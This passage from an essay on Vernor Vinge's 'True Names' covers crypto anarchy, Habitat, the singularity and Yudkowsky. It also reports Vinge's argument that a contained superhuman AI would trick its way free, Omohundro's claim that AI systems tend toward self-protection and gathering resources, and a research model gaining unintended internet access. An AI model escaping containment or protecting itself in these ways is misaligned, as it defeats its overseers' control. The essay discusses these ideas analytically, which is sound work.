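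Since then, both encryption and surveillance have spread. The US government had dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption in January 2000, and Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, treats forty years of American attempts to limit cryptography as a failure. Popular messaging services now encrypt conversations by default. But in 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting communications records in bulk. Rogaway (2015) told fellow cryptographers that they had moral obligations they rarely discussed. According to SFcrowsnest, May did not foresee legitimate companies using similar methods for advertising and profit.

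Digital cash arrived with Bitcoin in 2008, and Epstein traces several of Bitcoin's components to proposals on the Cypherpunks list. Near the end of his life, May was disgusted that Bitcoin exchanges demanded passports and reported suspicious customers to the authorities. Abbate judges that crypto anarchy has not come about, because strong encryption neither led the public to reject the law nor stopped governments from enforcing it.

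### Habitat

Morningstar was already running a virtual world when he introduced May to Salin in 1987. He and Farmer had begun building Habitat in 1985 at Lucasfilm Games, for an online service whose customers owned the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. Each player used a joystick to move a cartoon figure called an avatar through some 20,000 connected scenes. Whatever the player typed appeared in a speech balloon over the avatar's head.

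All this had to work over a telephone line at 300 baud, the speed of Vinge's own modem. A central computer kept track of the world and sent each player's computer short messages about what was there and what was happening, and the player's computer drew the picture. Describing a tree took only a handful of numbers. A more powerful computer could draw the same tree in fine detail, and its user could stand beside the tree and talk with someone on a simpler machine. Vinge's Portal reduces the data needed in much the same way.

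In *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, Morningstar and Farmer (1990) name "True Names" as a notable inspiration, along with childhood make-believe, role-playing games and other influences too blended to separate. Abbate reports that Habitat's currency, the token, bore Vinge's portrait. But Morningstar and Farmer say they made the messages compact because the line was slow, so they need not have taken that idea from the novella.

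Their main conclusion was that the people in a virtual world matter more than the technology that displays it. The evidence is in stories that Farmer wrote down in 1988, which also appear in the volume as *Habitat Anecdotes*. Farmer (2026) put them back online in *Recovering a Lost Document* after finding them in an old archive. In one story, about true names, Farmer wanted players to be able to hide which account they were using, but the online service wanted a command that would identify them. They compromised on a tit-for-tat rule, under which anyone who looked up another player's identity revealed their own to that player. Some people took offence at being identified straight away, and others never bothered to check.

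In another episode, players found a machine that sold dolls for 75 tokens and a pawn machine across town that paid 100 for them. Crystal balls cost 18,000 tokens and could be resold for 30,000. A new player received 2,000 tokens and, by spending everything on dolls each time, could afford a crystal ball after eight trips. Overnight, at least three players made between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens each, and the money supply grew fivefold. One of the organizers was later elected sheriff by a landslide, although nobody had decided what a sheriff could do. The players voted on the question, but the trial ended before their votes could take effect.

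The designers' plans often failed. Farmer spent weeks building a treasure hunt that one player finished within eight hours, before almost half the others had found the first important clue. Dynamist Blog quotes Morningstar as saying that the games players invented were "much more directly in tune with what people immediately wanted". The operators could still change the rules and undo mistakes, and in 2022 Farmer criticized blockchain tokens for having no such remedy after a theft or fraud. May's untraceable cash would have the same defect, probably in a worse form, because the victim could not trace the money.

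### Pesce, Hillis, Maes and Ford

Pesce helped create VRML, a language for putting three-dimensional scenes on the web. In "True Magic", written in 1999, he claims that people devoted their careers to realizing Vinge's vision and adds, "I was one of them." But Wired's *TechnoPagans* (1995) had reported that Pesce took Gibson's description of cyberspace as a call to arms. Both writers may have influenced him, but the earlier profile is a reason not to credit Vinge alone.

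Pesce also takes the magic in the story seriously. He thinks an object in a virtual world has its properties only because the people there agree to treat it as having them, and that meaning in ordinary life arises in the same way. But the software matters too, since the walls of the warlocks' castle hold regardless of what visitors believe. Douglas Crockford, who founded a company with Morningstar and Farmer, criticized VRML worlds in 1997 for putting 3D graphics ahead of social life. He noted that most socializing on the internet still took place in text.

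Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors working at once, and in a 1992 article he recommended Gibson and "True Names" to readers who wanted to know what virtual worlds might be like. His essay for the volume, first published in 1997, is about the speed of change. Engineers plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, where repeated doubling makes a reassuring straight line. On an ordinary scale the same figures curve steeply upward, and Hillis takes this as a sign that humanity is turning into something else. The graph alone is not evidence of that, because an exponential curve looks equally dramatic wherever the plot ends.

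Hillis's better argument is that people increasingly depend on one another and on machines. Few could now survive alone, and people specialize more and more, like cells in a body. Erythrina joins herself to the network on purpose, but in Hillis's account everyone is already being drawn in without choosing to. He calls himself a relic and writes, "I imagine that caterpillars are skeptical of butterflies," and the prospect both frightens and thrills him.

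Maes, also of the MIT Media Lab, wrote about software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and then handle tasks such as sorting mail without step-by-step instructions. These agents are a simpler form of the programs Minsky expected, which would understand what people intend. Ford, a science fiction writer, contributed "Eventful History: Version 1.x".

Reviewers have disagreed about how well the essays lasted. May left out web addresses because he expected the book to outlive them, but the volume went on sale with essays about the NII and export rules that no longer applied. In January 2002 Hettinga (2002), in *True Names reviewed on /*, forwarded a message to the Cypherpunks that called the volume required reading. Gyford (2003), in *Creating a 1980s virtual world*, complained that essays on cryptography were "padding the volume out" and preferred the one on Habitat. *StillTrueNames*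 found that contributors other than Stallman added remarkably little to Vinge and Minsky. By 2026 May's subjects looked current again. SFcrowsnest found several of his forecasts about the internet's darker uses remarkably accurate, and valued the Habitat essay mainly as a measure of how far online games had come.

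## Influence on ideas about AI and the singularity, 1983 to 2026

When Vinge wrote "True Names", he had been thinking for seventeen years about how computers could enlarge minds. *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024), a blog post published the day after his death that March, describes "Bookworm, Run!" as foreshadowing much of his career. Vinge wrote that story in 1962 as a high school senior, and Analog magazine published it in March 1966.

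### From "Bookworm, Run!" to the singularity

In his notes to the story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister thought the plot dull apart from the experiments on a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the man for a sequel.

Scientists in a military complex under Michigan join the chimpanzee, Norman, to a computer and mistakenly leave it connected to an archive of everything the US government knows. The archive's output, normally about 10 billion bits a day, rises ten-thousandfold. Most of the technicians blame a mechanical error, but by then Norman has absorbed about as much information as the archive contains. He escapes, and in under six hours he evades an army and deduces that a Soviet spy ring exists. Soldiers catch him only because he wanders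 too far from his computer and can no longer think coherently.

The general in charge wants to ban the technique, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". Then he learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and that one of their leaders intends to be next, so he decides he has to go ahead.

Vinge later tried to write something like the sequel, but John W. Campbell, Analog's editor, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, show them as children or disguise them. "True Names" largely follows this advice. The Mailman hides behind a teleprinter, Pollack and Erythrina are superhuman only briefly, and the story stops before Erythrina has finished changing.

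In the novella's closing lines, Pollack reflects that processors keep getting faster and memories larger, so everyone will eventually have the power he gave up. Abbate reports that Pesce took this to mean that the singularity would reach all of humanity. Vinge had not yet used that word, but the story already contains part of the idea. Erythrina expects to be slow only until she designs faster processors for herself, and a mind that improves its own hardware can then improve it again, faster.

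Vinge used the word "singularity" in a one-page article in the magazine Omni in January 1983. *Technological singularity*, an encyclopedia article archived in 2014, credits him with coining "technological singularity" and explains his comparison with a black hole. Physics cannot predict what happens at the centre of a black hole, and Vinge thought people would also be unable to predict events once minds greater than their own existed. He added that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between.

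### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) gave the full argument in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium that also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He later revised these dates, allowing fifty years in the Wired interview, which Elon University dates to January 1995, and telling Hafner in 2001 that the most likely period was 2020 to 2040. He thought that a machine that equalled a human might become much better than human in "maybe 36 hours".

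The essay lists four ways this could happen. People might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up, together with its users. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

"True Names" covers three of the four, leaving out biology. The Mailman is a program that people wrote, but it becomes aware only as it spreads through a network, so it fits partly under each of the first two. Pollack and Erythrina are people who use computers to expand their minds, as Norman did.

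Vinge took the rest of the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had described it in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge rejected this proviso, writing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

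Vinge did not think governments could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The general in "Bookworm, Run!" reaches the same conclusion when he hears about the dog. In "True Names", the NSA's managers stop their project, but the danger comes from a copy they did not know about.

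Vinge also did not believe that people could keep such a mind locked up and use its results safely, as the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to think for every half minute of the masters' time, and Vinge argues that the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. But there may be no workable plan to find, however long the prisoner thinks, and masters who accepted only answers they could check would be harder to trick. Still, they built the machine to get ideas they could not have had themselves, and the most valuable of those may be the hardest to check. Vinge similarly objects that built-in rules of conduct strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and that competitors would prefer an unrestricted one.

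Unlike this fast prisoner, the Mailman thinks slowly. If it ran about 1,500 times slower than a person, it would get only a fiftieth of a second of thought in half a minute. It is dangerous because nobody is looking for it, it has years to work, and faster programs without awareness act for it. By 1993 Vinge considered such a being unlikely. In a passage with a note citing "True Names", he called it a "far-fetched possibility" that people might get a human-level mind out of weak hardware by accepting one that was "literally slow". He thought it more likely that the software would take many failed attempts, so that the first self-aware machine would run on hardware much more powerful than a brain.

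Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. In August 1992 Thinking Machines, the company behind Hillis's Connection Machine, held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which would have made 1992 computers as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge wrote that in that case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

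### Would enlarged people be safer?

Vinge thought that people who spoke of superhuman intelligence paid too much attention to AI and too little to what he called intelligence amplification. He argued that evolution had solved the hardest problems in making human minds, so adding to those minds should be easier than building one from nothing. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it, and treating the internet as a tool that combines people and machines. He also said that a direct link to the brain carrying just 100 bits a second would help people who had lost abilities to a stroke. In "True Names", twelve years earlier, Erythrina has a program that covers for the effects of her stroke.

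Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was a safer route, but admitted that he had not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

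In the novella, the program built from scratch is the tyrant, while Erythrina, the enhanced human, can be trusted. Pollack is relieved that the fate of the species depends on her, but in 1993 Vinge gave a reason to worry about depending on an enhanced human.

Vinge also asked what would become of someone who lived for thousands of years, a question neither character raises. A mind that never grew would end up "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To avoid that, it would have to grow, and he doubted how much fellow feeling the larger mind could have for the one it started as. He compared the change, in speaking to Kelly, to tipping a thimble of indigo dye into a bathtub, then a swimming pool and finally the Atlantic. Erythrina's goodwill is the only safeguard in the last pages of "True Names", and if Vinge was right about growth, it might be diluted in the same way.

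### What Yudkowsky read on page 47

Vinge's best-documented influence on an AI thinker was on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (1998) described borrowing "True Names" from a library and reading the second paragraph of page 47. He quoted its prediction that creating greater intelligences will bring history to "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation fails and people need new models. He recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

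But the sentence comes from Vinge's commentary on "Bookworm, Run!", not from the novella. Yudkowsky was quoting it from *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that Baen published in 1987. Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, reproduces words from the same passage of that edition. In *The Collected Stories*, the passage comes after "Bookworm, Run!".

In the 1987 collection *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, the paragraph in which Yudkowsky found his vocation was probably in the introduction to "True Names". Worlds Without End lists "Bookworm, Run!" first in the collection and the novella second. Author Wars notes that every story had a short introduction but only "Long Shot" had an afterword. "Bookworm, Run!" fills about thirty pages in both Analog and the collection, so it would have ended shortly before page 47. If so, the paragraph was on the page before the novella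 began, although it was about a different story.

The passage did not make Yudkowsky cautious either. Within a few months he had published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", that urged people to bring the singularity about. He was sure that the "Powers", Vinge's name for superhuman minds in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), would be ethical and that he would survive to become one. In a September 1998 message he accepted that even ethical Powers might take people apart for their atoms, but he still thought that pursuing the singularity was "the only sane way to go". He did not mention the Mailman, although he had read at least part of the book it appears in. His later work on making AI safe grew out of his interest in the singularity, so Vinge deserves some credit for it, but the warning was not what first interested him.

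In a letter that Dr. Dobb's Journal published in March 2000, Yudkowsky held that Vinge had meant simply that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do. He complained that people had confused this idea with two others. Some used "singularity" for any steep graph of progress. Others, himself included, had half-seriously speculated about progress becoming infinite. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes one year because the researchers are twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. The sum is correct, but the argument assumes that research depends only on how fast the researchers think, and ignores the time needed to build factories and run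 experiments.

### Other evidence of influence

In that letter, Yudkowsky's example from Vinge's fiction was the opening of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where enhanced minds become better at enhancing themselves. The novel also contains a more obvious warning than "True Names" does. According to SF Encyclopedia, scientists unknowingly release the Blight, an entity that destroys intelligent life across the galaxy.

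There is less testimony about the Mailman and Erythrina. Minsky used the Mailman as a warning in 1984. In January 2000 the computer scientists Kirstie Bellman and Christopher Landauer cited the novella in an *Applied Artificial Intelligence* article on designing virtual worlds. According to Abbate, they used it to support their view that such worlds would need software agents with much more open-ended purposes. They wanted more capable agents and were not writing about how to control them. The tributes from Hillis and from Kelly's internet veterans concern virtual worlds and network policy.

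Many other ideas about AI only resemble those in "True Names". In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it succeed. The Mailman behaves this way, but that does not mean Omohundro got the idea from Vinge. Runaway AI was not a new idea when Vinge wrote, as the University of Houston noted in a broadcast tribute to him in June 2024. D. F. Jones had described a world ruled by computers in his 1966 novel *Colossus*. According to the broadcast, Minsky's and Vinge's warnings now "echo with striking accuracy". That is a judgement about their foresight, and the broadcast includes no example of anyone who acted on the warnings.

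Vinge's wider influence comes more from what he wrote after the novella. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* credits his novels *The Peace War* (1984) and *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) with introducing the singularity, and says the idea has guided many visions of technology since. It overlooks the Omni article, but it also does not trace the idea to "True Names". Vinge himself came to see his ideas of the 1960s as a product of what Good and the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, among others, had "put into the air".

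### Can anyone learn from such a story?

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against treating fiction as evidence in "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", an essay of October 2007. He complained that people often responded to talk of advanced AI by citing the *Terminator* films or *The Matrix*. He argued that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to choose one at every step and chooses what makes a good story. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen. People know the events are invented, but they still reason from them as if they were a recorded case.

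Much of what happens in "True Names" serves the story. The Mailman is slow partly because its delays make a good mystery, and two hackers can defeat it because the heroes of an adventure usually win. Erythrina proves trustworthy because Vinge wrote her that way, so her behavior is not evidence that amplified humans would be trustworthy.

In 1993 Vinge suggested that science fiction writers had felt the singularity first, because they had to work out in detail what technology might do and kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Companies paid him to help with this kind of exercise. Lawrence Wilkinson, co-founder of the planning firm Global Business Network, told Hafner that Vinge could imagine things that nobody could prove but that were "consistent with what we know". Wilkinson also credited him with helping to turn around at least two technology companies, though as a satisfied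 client Wilkinson was not an independent source.

The two positions are less opposed than they look. The plot of "Bookworm, Run!" is not evidence for anything, but Vinge's failure to continue it led him to a general argument that readers can judge without believing the story about the chimpanzee. That argument, rather than a story, persuaded Yudkowsky on page 47. The Mailman can be useful in the same way, because the danger in its instructions follows from the instructions themselves and would be just as real if Vinge had never written the novella. The story cannot show how likely anyone is to build such a program or whether it would succeed.

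### The story and present AI

Around 2010, Abbate wrote that only one technical element of the novella, self-aware programs with their own desires that could act spontaneously, seemed "nowhere near achievement". She added that few people seemed to fear an attack by such software. People still dispute whether any program is self-aware, but the rest of her assessment is out of date.

Vinge's warlocks take it for granted that no simulator can fool a person for long. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the university where Vinge earned his doctorate, published "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test". Judges typed with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to adopt a human persona, and about 36 percent of the time when it had not. The conversation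 in which Vinge joked that he was a simulator was about as long as these tests, but DON.MAC passed as a person among the warlocks for much longer. Pollack had reasoned that a program with a real mind would be too large to run at the speed of conversation. Today's programs talk at full speed, but it is unclear whether they have more than what he called the "symptoms" of being a person.

Minsky's forecast about programming has also largely come true. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, coined the term "vibe coding" for the practice of telling an AI model in ordinary language what software you want and accepting the code it writes.

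A recent parallel to the Mailman is a containment failure at OpenAI. In "Managing frontier AI risk", a report of November 2026, the company described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Vinge's imaginary prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than his captors, would have more than a year to think in those 35 seconds. Current models write many times faster than people, but far less than a million times faster.

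OpenAI was able to pause its work, whereas Vinge's NSA team lost track of the kernel that became the Mailman. Companies train today's leading models on vast amounts of data, and running them takes expensive hardware.

Nobody has uploaded a human mind or built a Portal like Pollack's. In 1993 Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building an AI from scratch. People now use AI to extend their abilities, but the largest advances have been in the programs themselves.
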